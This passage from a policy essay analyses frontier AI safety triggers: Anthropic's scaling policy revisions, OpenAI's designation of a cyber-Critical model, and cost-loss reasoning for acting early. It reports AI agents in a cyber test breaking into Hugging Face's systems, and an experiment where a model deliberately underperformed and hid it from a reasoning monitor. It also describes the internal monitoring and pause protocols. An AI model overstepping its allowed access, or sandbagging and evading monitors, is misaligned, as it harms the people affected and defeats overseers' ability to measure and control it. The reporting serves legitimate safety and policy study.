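Anthropic had similar doubts about its models' ability to do AI research. One of its danger levels was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model reached that level, Anthropic had to explain in writing the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and how the company had reduced those risks.

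When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 did not reach the danger level, but said that ruling out that level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

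The policy as written let Anthropic carry on if it made its case and required the full safeguards if it did not. Here Anthropic maintained that it had made the case, but it also produced a document much like the one the policy would have required if it had failed. This added a fairly small burden. The danger level also called for ASL-3 security, but Anthropic already had that in place because of its doubts about biology, so the remaining work was mostly analysis and writing. A company can reasonably start that work on much weaker evidence than it would need before halting its training runs.

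Later evidence has not shown whether the early reports were necessary. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. But in early 2026 Anthropic had changed its definition of the danger level to AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, so a finding that Opus 5 falls short of the new level doesn't directly show whether the old one has been reached.

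### Cybersecurity from High to Critical

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. As in biology, the rating was a precaution, but later evidence supports it better than it supports the biology ratings. By September, OpenAI had assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Its models had also saturated the two sets of tests it used to assess that level, so it had retired them. This is evidence about the later models, and GPT-5.3-Codex itself might have been just short of High. If so, OpenAI applied the rating a few months early at most.

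The rating also had a lasting effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. OpenAI could build on several months of this work when the next model came close to Critical.

That model was GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, before its release, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the evidence came from internal tests over the previous few days and from expert assessments, and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

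- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra in which it could act through tools, including training and testing. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, on September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model.

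### What settled the doubt about Astra

Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the cyber tests. The AI security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI ran the other two.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
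| Sandbox Bench: software like that used to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: reverse engineering, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Test scores alone could have misled OpenAI. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in a browser component, but it may have remembered some of them from training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this version and found two previously unreported flaws during the test.

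The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra was given an ordinary user account on a well-defended operating system and within 12 hours found a way to take full control.

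It is debatable whether this fully meets the definition, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. But Irregular's targets were different, and failure against them doesn't change the fact that an attack worked elsewhere. The designation required some judgement about the word "many", but little doubt remained that Astra could find and exploit new flaws in well-defended software by itself.

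OpenAI reached this conclusion in under four weeks, while the doubts about biology had lasted more than a year. Safe tests can match the real danger more closely in cybersecurity than in biology. Researchers can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine, which is almost the dangerous act itself but without a victim. They can then check whether the attack worked and report the flaws to the software's makers. In biology, developers have to rely on questions, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks. A trigger based on doubt may therefore stay active for years in biology, while the doubt in cybersecurity may last only until the tests are done.

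Doubt about later models may last longer, even in cybersecurity, if they can secretly fail tests on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to do this covertly. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to.

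### What the 25 days allowed

The delay gave OpenAI time to run the long expert tests and strengthen its safeguards for customers. In a test using jailbreaks meant to get help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that worked, and put countermeasures in place. Four outside companies tested the protections and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

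OpenAI also had time to plan a limited release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations on September 3, and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. Most users get a version that rarely helps build attacks. In OpenAI's tests, this version completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, while the version for approved defenders completed 92 percent.

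Inside the company, OpenAI extended its monitoring to cover every step of the model's work. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. On August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because OpenAI had not yet moved them to the new, more secure systems.

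Some of this work had started before August 7 because of an earlier incident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by restricting what its models could do in its research systems and pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Without the incident, OpenAI would have had less of the new security in place when the doubt about Astra arose, and 25 days might not have been enough.

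### What was already too late

By August 7, OpenAI had already been training Astra and using it internally, and some of that work did not meet the standards it now considered necessary. Earlier monitoring had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses that OpenAI thought riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Better controls could protect the weights from then on, but they could not undo an earlier theft or reveal what the model had done in an unmonitored run. OpenAI has reported neither problem with Astra. But its rules called for safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and part of Astra's development was already over.

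The break-in at Hugging Face also shows that serious harm could come from models below the Critical level. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It was not using those safeguards in its own research systems, and a more sensitive test for the Critical level would not have fixed that.

OpenAI was still working on Astra during the 25 days between the two announcements and may have improved it somewhat, but the main change was in what OpenAI knew about the model. Astra was probably at or very near the Critical level when the doubt first arose. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol had been so large that there was almost no buffer in capability, so the 25 days should not be taken as the size of the buffer.

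To have the controls ready for Astra, OpenAI would have needed to act on a forecast while the model was still in training, as Anthropic did after Sonnet 3.7. Its timing was better for later versions of Astra. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for those versions, until stricter security requirements were in place, and restarted the run on August 28.

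## The costs of acting too early and too late

Whether OpenAI should have acted earlier on Astra depends on how harmful false alarms and misses are. Karnofsky argues in his paper on tripwires that costly safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost. The costs include any delay or restriction of useful applications, which he thinks could be large enough to make this standard hard to meet.

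### When acting early pays

To turn this principle into a rule for the trigger point, a developer needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguards could otherwise be ready.
- *C* is the cost of acting now.
- *L* is the expected loss if the capability arrives unguarded.
- *e* is the share of that loss the safeguards prevent.

A developer that waits expects to lose *p* × *L*. One that acts pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose whatever the safeguards fail to prevent. Acting is better when its total is smaller:

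```
C + p × (1 − e) × L  <  p × L

which is the same as   p  >  C / (e × L)
```

Weather forecasting has a similar rule, the cost-loss model. A road crew should salt a road when the chance of ice is greater than the cost of salting divided by the loss that salting prevents.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an unguarded model would bring a 5 percent chance of $100 billion in damage, so *L* is $5 billion. The safeguards would prevent 80 percent of that and cost $200 million. The developer should then act once *p* passes 200 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 5 percent. Changing one input at a time moves the trigger a long way:

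| Change to the example | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 5% |
| The chance of catastrophe is 1 percent | 25% |
| The damage would be $10 billion | 50% |
| The damage would be $1 trillion | 0.5% |
| The safeguards prevent 40 percent of the loss | 10% |
| The safeguards cost $2 billion | 50% |
| The safeguards cost $20 million | 0.5% |

Karnofsky looked for tripwires where the threat had a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. Damages in this range are realistic. He cites an estimate of $10 billion for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and estimates in the trillions for COVID-19.

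*C* is easy to overstate. If the developer will need the safeguards next year anyway, it will have to pay to build them whether or not it acts now. Acting now adds only the expense of running them for an extra year and the disruption they cause in that time. The full cost counts against acting early only if the capability might never arrive, or if better and cheaper safeguards might become available first.

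### Inputs nobody can check yet

A developer can measure part of *C* once it has installed the safeguards. It can't yet measure the other inputs, because they concern a capability no model has shown, attackers who have not yet tried, and damage that has not happened.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make a serious effort to estimate *L*. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrative priors. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

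Even the current losses from cybercrime are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a new model added 1 percent to that, the added loss over a year would be $5 billion, as in the example. But it could range from $1 billion to $10 billion, which puts the trigger between 25 and 2.5 percent. The FBI counted only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. One percent of that is less than the safeguards cost, so someone who used this figure would never act. Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because it covers only what victims reported.

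Errors also compound along a chain of steps. If an attack has five steps and a model has a 60 percent chance of completing each, the whole attack succeeds 8 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if the chance is 50 percent. A ten-point error, which would be hard to notice in any one step, changes *L* by a factor of 2.5 when it occurs in all five.

One careful developer could therefore set the trigger at 2 percent and another at 20 percent, and no available evidence would show which was right. The rule is still useful for finding out what they disagree about. If one thinks the safeguards would cost ten times as much as the other does, they can at least investigate the cost.

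A regulator can leave *C* out by deciding how much risk to tolerate and then using a risk model to find the capability level at which an AI model would exceed that limit, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes. If the limit were an expected loss of $100 million, the trigger in the example would be 2 percent however much the safeguards cost. This avoids disputes over the cost of safeguards, but it still requires estimates of *p* and *L*.

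A company that counts only its own losses can follow the rule correctly and still act far too late for everyone else, because most of *L* would fall on the public. If a company expected to bear only 5 percent of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, it would put its own *L* at $250 million. A $200 million safeguard would then pay for itself only if the company was certain that the capability was coming.

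### From a probability to a test score

Developers observe scores, so they need to know which score corresponds to their chosen *p*. Signal detection theory, first developed for problems such as telling aircraft from noise on a radar screen, gives a method for finding that score. The method requires knowing how models with and without the relevant property tend to score, and how common the property is.

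Suppose one new model in 100 is near the capability, meaning that the capability would arrive before the safeguards. Suppose also that these models score 70 on average and other models score 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If the safeguards cost $200 million, the trigger belongs where the chance that a model is near passes 5 percent, at a score of about 68. A trigger there misses 43 percent of the near models and fires on about 3 percent of the others. If the safeguards cost $20 million, the trigger belongs at a score between 56 and 57, where it misses only 9 percent of the near models but fires on 26 percent of the others.

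A better test reduces both errors. If the two averages were 30 points apart, the trigger for the $200 million safeguards would miss 17 percent of the models it should catch and fire on 2 percent of the others.

Most alarms will be false even when the trigger is in the right place. With the cheaper safeguards, about 97 percent of alarms in this example are false, but acting on the alarms is still correct. So a run of false alarms doesn't show that a company was too cautious. To show that, a critic would have to argue that the safeguards cost more, or that the danger was smaller or less likely, than the company thought.

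### What false alarms cost

Safeguards against misuse block some legitimate work. If a filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless requests and the service receives a billion harmless requests a day, it turns away a million of them. The loss is small for a student asking about enzymes but may be large for someone defending a computer network. Karnofsky notes that models with strong cyber skills might be at least as useful for finding and patching flaws as for attacking them. Some safeguards interfere with legitimate work more than others. Shah and colleagues warn that removing a dangerous capability from a model altogether may impair its useful applications too much to be practical.

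There is little evidence on overall cost. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had been able to apply its ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but its announcement gives no figure. The report is still useful because Anthropic applied these safeguards as a precaution and kept them in place. We can infer little from it about the cost of a pause or of security against states, which Anthropic thought might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

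Delay can be far more expensive than filtering. If users would gain $10 billion a year from a new model, holding it back for four weeks would cost them about $770 million. With the other inputs from the example, a developer should accept that delay only if *p* is above 19 percent. The benefit to users is as hard to estimate as the danger, and the delay may postpone some of it rather than eliminate it.

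Competitors affect the calculation in two ways. A company that slows down may lose customers and influence to less careful competitors, which raises *C*. If a competitor then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the first company's safeguards also prevent less harm. Suppose the danger would last a year, but a competitor releases such a model after three months. The safeguards would then prevent 20 percent of the loss instead of 80 percent, and the trigger would rise from 5 to 20 percent. Karnofsky points out that weak security can also help careless competitors, since they can steal the model and run it with few precautions. Competition is therefore partly a reason to secure model weights early.

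A false alarm can also direct effort to the wrong safeguard. In 2024, Karnofsky argued that strong security for model weights would probably be useful even against risks nobody had thought of. After working on Anthropic's policy, he worried that the company's focus on protecting weights had drawn effort away from ordinary security improvements that guard against many threats. Both views can be right, since a safeguard can be worth having and still get too much attention. Together, they suggest that a developer acting on weak evidence should start with measures that would help against several dangers.

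Finally, people may stop believing the alarms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. If each such alarm has a 5 percent chance of being right, there is a 60 percent chance that the first ten are all wrong. Outsiders may also mistake a successful safeguard for a false alarm, because no harm occurs in either case. Anthropic found that its uncertainty weakened its case when it tried to persuade others to act. A developer could protect its credibility somewhat by stating a probability with each alarm, so that people don't take "we can't rule it out" for a prediction.

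### What misses cost

A developer can remove safeguards after a false alarm, but it may be unable to recover from acting too late, because nobody can recall stolen or published weights. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky argued that training models even slightly larger than the best ones of the time was somewhat risky, because a stolen model that seemed harmless might become dangerous later. He adds in the tripwire paper that a stolen model with strong cyber skills might make it easier to steal the next one.

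If work on a safeguard starts too late, the safeguard won't be ready when it is needed, and the delay can be as long as its lead time. Laws also take time to pass. An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, warned that governments might be too late if they waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took 24 months to legislate.

Tests add a delay of their own. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a theoretical model of it. They place dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous an AI system is. They assume that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *r* per unit of the scale, the chance of having noticed that a system has passed a threshold is

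```
1 − exp(−r × distance past the threshold)
```

The chance that the developer has noticed the crossing is zero at the moment it happens. If *r* is 1 per doubling of capability, the chance rises to 63 percent one doubling past the threshold and 95 percent after three doublings, which take a year if capability doubles every four months. A developer that wanted 95 percent confidence of noticing in time would have to set its trigger three doublings below the threshold.

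Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits the delay. Their model can't be used to determine the right split, because *r* is unknown for real tests and the model leaves out false alarms, so it covers only the costs of acting too late.

Misses do less harm when society can respond after the first incidents. Karnofsky gives the example of criminals using AI for fraud on a large scale. Banks would invest more in detection, perhaps using the same AI, and might limit the damage before it became severe. He thinks advance commitments are better suited to dangers that could arrive as a few large catastrophes than to those that build up through many small incidents. In the rule, the chance to learn from early incidents lowers *L* and moves the trigger later. A pandemic would give society much less chance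 to learn before the damage was done.

### Cheap steps first

So far, the developer has made a single decision about one package of safeguards. It can do better by splitting the package and giving each part its own trigger. The underlying principle, which Karnofsky states in the tripwire paper, is that the less a safeguard costs, the less evidence of danger is needed before using it.

The table splits the $200 million package from the example into three steps and adds a pause. The figures are again illustrative, and each row shows only what that step adds to the ones above it.

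| Step | Added cost | Added share of loss prevented | Worth taking when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing, and notifying the authorities | $5 million | 10% | 1% |
| Building safeguards without switching them on | $30 million | 20% | 3% |
| Restricting release | $165 million | 50% | 6.6% |
| Pausing development | $1 billion | 10% | never |

The early steps prevent some of the loss because they shorten the time a dangerous model would be unguarded. If *p* is 4 percent, a developer that can only choose between the whole package and nothing does best to wait, with an expected loss of $200 million. A developer that takes only the first two steps spends $35 million and expects to lose another $140 million, for a total of $175 million. If the capability turns out not to be near, it has wasted $35 million instead of $200 million.

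The pause is never worthwhile here because it costs more than it could save, even if the capability were certain to arrive. If *L* were $50 billion, the pause would be worthwhile whenever the chance of the capability arriving was above 20 percent. People who want an early pause usually have losses of at least that size in mind.

More testing also helps because the results can change the decision. In the original example, acting and waiting both have an expected cost of $250 million when *p* is 5 percent. A developer that knew for certain whether the capability would arrive too soon would pay for the safeguards only when it needed them, and its expected cost would fall to $60 million. Perfect information would therefore be worth $190 million, compared with only $38 million at a *p* of 1 percent. Real tests are far from perfect, but they too are most valuable near the trigger, where the expected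 costs of acting and waiting are closest.

Developers can also release a model in steps. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for each way of releasing a model, with ordinary public access through the developer's own systems set at 1. The factor is below 1 for trusted users and can be above 1 for open weights, because anyone can copy the model and remove its protections. If those two factors were 0.1 and 3, the trigger in the example would be 50 percent for trusted users, 5 percent for the public and 1.7 percent for open weights. A model could therefore be past the trigger for open release but far short of the one for trusted users. However, Anterola and colleagues consider their evidence weakest for these factors.

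Sometimes the best early step is a review, because the developer does not yet know which response would help. Karnofsky suggests this for AI that is much better than professionals at persuasion. Automatically restricting such a model could make the problem worse, because rule-breakers would have a systematic advantage if only they could use it for politics. Letting everyone use it might be safer.

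Graded responses do less for weight security, since limiting a model's release does not stop someone from stealing its weights. They also make it tempting to keep taking easy steps when a harder one is due. But they reduce the pressure on the people who judge the tests, who can more easily admit that a model might have a dangerous capability when this leads only to more tests. Karnofsky has described strong pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked certain capabilities when the alternative was a unilateral pause, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

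### Evidence, precaution and the compromise

Some people want triggers to take effect only on strong evidence. Calls for "evidence-based policy" multiplied during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The Transformer article observed that many of the people making these calls doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. The case for requiring strong evidence is reasonable, because the costs of safeguards are immediate, while *L* is a guess that can justify almost anything if it is large enough. At an *L* of $10 trillion, the trigger in the example falls to 0.0025 percent, and no test can show that a danger is less likely than that. Karnofsky also acknowledges a more basic objection, that the effects of innovation are too hard to predict for anyone to weigh costs and benefits in advance.

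The difficulty is what to accept as evidence. Transformer replied that, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will have happened. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to research and prepare safeguards against severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities involved. But they give priority to risks where they can foresee how the capability might arise, and leave more speculative ones for later. Someone who insists on evidence could accept this approach if they count test results as evidence, but not if they count only actual damage.

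Others think no buffer is conservative enough. Tests can never fully rule out a capability, and Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments are unlikely to satisfy people who believe the risks are huge and imminent. He was close to that position in 2023. He thought it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 percent if transformative AI came soon. On those estimates, the world was already past any sensible trigger point. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, there would have been a global pause, backed by regulation and possibly lasting decades.

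He supported if-then commitments anyway, partly because he feared a badly designed pause. If only some countries took part, or if a ban covered large training runs but not work on better methods, progress could be faster after the pause than before it. People might also conclude that its advocates had "cried wolf". He thought a conditional pause could attract much wider support, including from people who considered the risks far-fetched, expected researchers to solve the problems in time, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Those who expected the capability soon would get safeguards soon, while those who didn't would expect the commitment to require little more than testing. People could also agree to one condition for a pause without accepting that it was the only one.

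One commenter on the 2023 post cited surveys suggesting that the public would support a strongly enforced global pause. Another compared fears about AI to a warning that an asteroid will hit within a year when there is no sign of one.

A buffer makes the compromise harder to maintain. People can agree that a model able to guide a novice through building a weapon needs strong safeguards even if they disagree about when one will exist. But where the buffer should go depends on *p*, and they disagree about *p*. A sceptic who accepts the basic commitment can reasonably object to a trigger three doublings early. The two sides can still agree to use a test score as the trigger without agreeing on what the score implies, as long as the test gives a clear score.

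In practice, the results were often unclear. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it reported in 2026 that this mostly had not happened. It blamed the ambiguous evidence and a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. The commitment had still led Anthropic to strengthen its own safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that the company cited competition when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

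## Who decides that a model is near the line

Under a company's own policy, the people who decide whether a model has met a trigger work for the company that will pay for the safeguards. Even honest employees can find reasons to wait, because there is usually evidence on both sides when a model is close to a danger level. They have to use judgement in choosing tests, interpreting results and revising the rule.

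The choice of test can matter a lot. Suppose a model's true capability is one standard error above the line. A single test will then put it below the line 16 percent of the time. If the developer could defend any of five tests, and the tests' errors were independent, at least one would put the model below the line 58 percent of the time. Errors in real tests tend to be correlated, which lowers that figure. But a team that expects its model to be below the line can still sincerely come to believe that the most reassuring test is the most realistic.

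Someone also has to interpret the results. In Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, the measured uplift fell just short of the company's limit, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true uplift could have been on either side. Revising the rule can matter more than either of these choices, because a new definition changes how the company interprets every later result. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy explicitly let the company replace a test after a model had triggered it.

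Who decides matters little while a model is far below the line, because any reasonable test gives the same answer. Disagreements start inside the buffer, where the trigger is supposed to take effect.

### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0 of the policy, it separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

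Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

The thresholds had also been hard to apply. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes Anthropic as finding them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Anthropic decided to ask for a strong argument that the risk was contained instead of specifying the tests more tightly. It explained that it could not yet say in much detail which evaluations would settle whether a model had passed a threshold. It conceded that developers might have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

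Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automating AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. It promises no delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which may well be the usual case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

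Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must say whether it has crossed any of its thresholds and why the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining risk. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

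Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its paid reporting programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Work toward a dated goal can start without waiting for a test result, so such goals suit safeguards with long lead times. But Anthropic doesn't treat them as hard commitments, and it judges for itself whether it has met them.

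Anthropic has amended the policy four times since:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Defined the AI research threshold as a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity; made clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
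| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report; guaranteed the full report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing sacrifices it had made, including very aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to Mythos. Though often critical of Anthropic, thezvi agreed that these sacrifices were large. They are good evidence of the company's motives, but they do not bind it to act the same way in future.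 In its policy, Anthropic goes only a little further, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where it has not promised to.

### Mythos 5 and the novel weapons threshold

In the Claude Mythos 5 system card of June 9, 2026, Anthropic stated that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. But it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

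The two statements are compatible because of how version 3.3 defines the threshold. A model crosses it only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise now needed to develop such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The model would have to enable this team to design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts. A model that saved the team months of work but left it still needing the specialist would be below the line.

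Anthropic had adopted this definition only two weeks before it published the system card. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in very similar terms in June. The old wording was more demanding in another respect, because the weapons had to be able to cause far more damage than COVID-19. So Mythos 5 might have stayed below the old threshold too, if its help did not extend to weapons that severe, but the two definitions alone are not enough to tell.

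Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", and there is a reasonable case for it. Almost any improvement in a model helps a skilled team somewhat, so "significantly help" is open to interpretation, while replacing a specialist would remove an identifiable obstacle. However, a model due out in early June is normally in testing by late May, so Anthropic probably had some idea of what Mythos 5 could do when it changed the definition.

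The new wording also works poorly as a trigger for early action, because it requires nothing until a model can replace the specialist. Anthropic did not add a lower threshold for models that help a great deal but fall short of that. This is surprising because its planned response to crossing CB-2 is mild enough to justify on fairly weak evidence. Anthropic would extend protections like those of ASL-3 to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. It may have taken some of these steps anyway, given the filtering Amodei described.

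### Two years of progress in one

The threshold for automating AI research came even closer to being met last summer. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring an 81-fold gain, as much as two baseline years.

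In version 3.4, Anthropic excluded from the threshold the case where AI tools speed up research enormously but overall progress stays constant or slows because other factors hold it back. Anthropic argued that the trend might just continue in that case, and it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The change took effect on July 8, and the next Risk Report described the company's models as of July 15.

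In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not reached the threshold by July 15, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had.

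The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's later estimate of the speed-up as of October ranged from 1.3 to 3. If the July figure was about as uncertain, the true factor had a slightly less than even chance of being above 2. The definition's other conditions would make it less likely that the threshold was met, but they are also matters of judgement.

The disagreement probably did little harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low and described the threshold as an early warning. If METR is right, triggering the threshold a few months late would have used up only part of the buffer.

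By autumn, a decision had become harder to avoid. thezvi mentions that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR published its findings on November 5. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, then wrote in a post that thezvi reproduces that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic made the decision itself within days and disclosed it in a filing for its stock market listing. On November 2, it had warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it happened. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner, whose article also credits a bot as an author, quotes the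 filings and found no separate announcement on the company's website. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo, gives the same account.

In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The word "expect" in the policy makes both positions possible. It also gives the threshold a buffer by letting a forecast trigger it. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late. But a trigger based on expectations is even harder for outsiders to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

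It is also unclear what the decision requires. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement does not apply yet. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

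In an essay on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice and said that no incident had prompted it. Discretion can therefore lead to more caution than the rules require, but a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

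### Would an earlier author have pulled the trigger?

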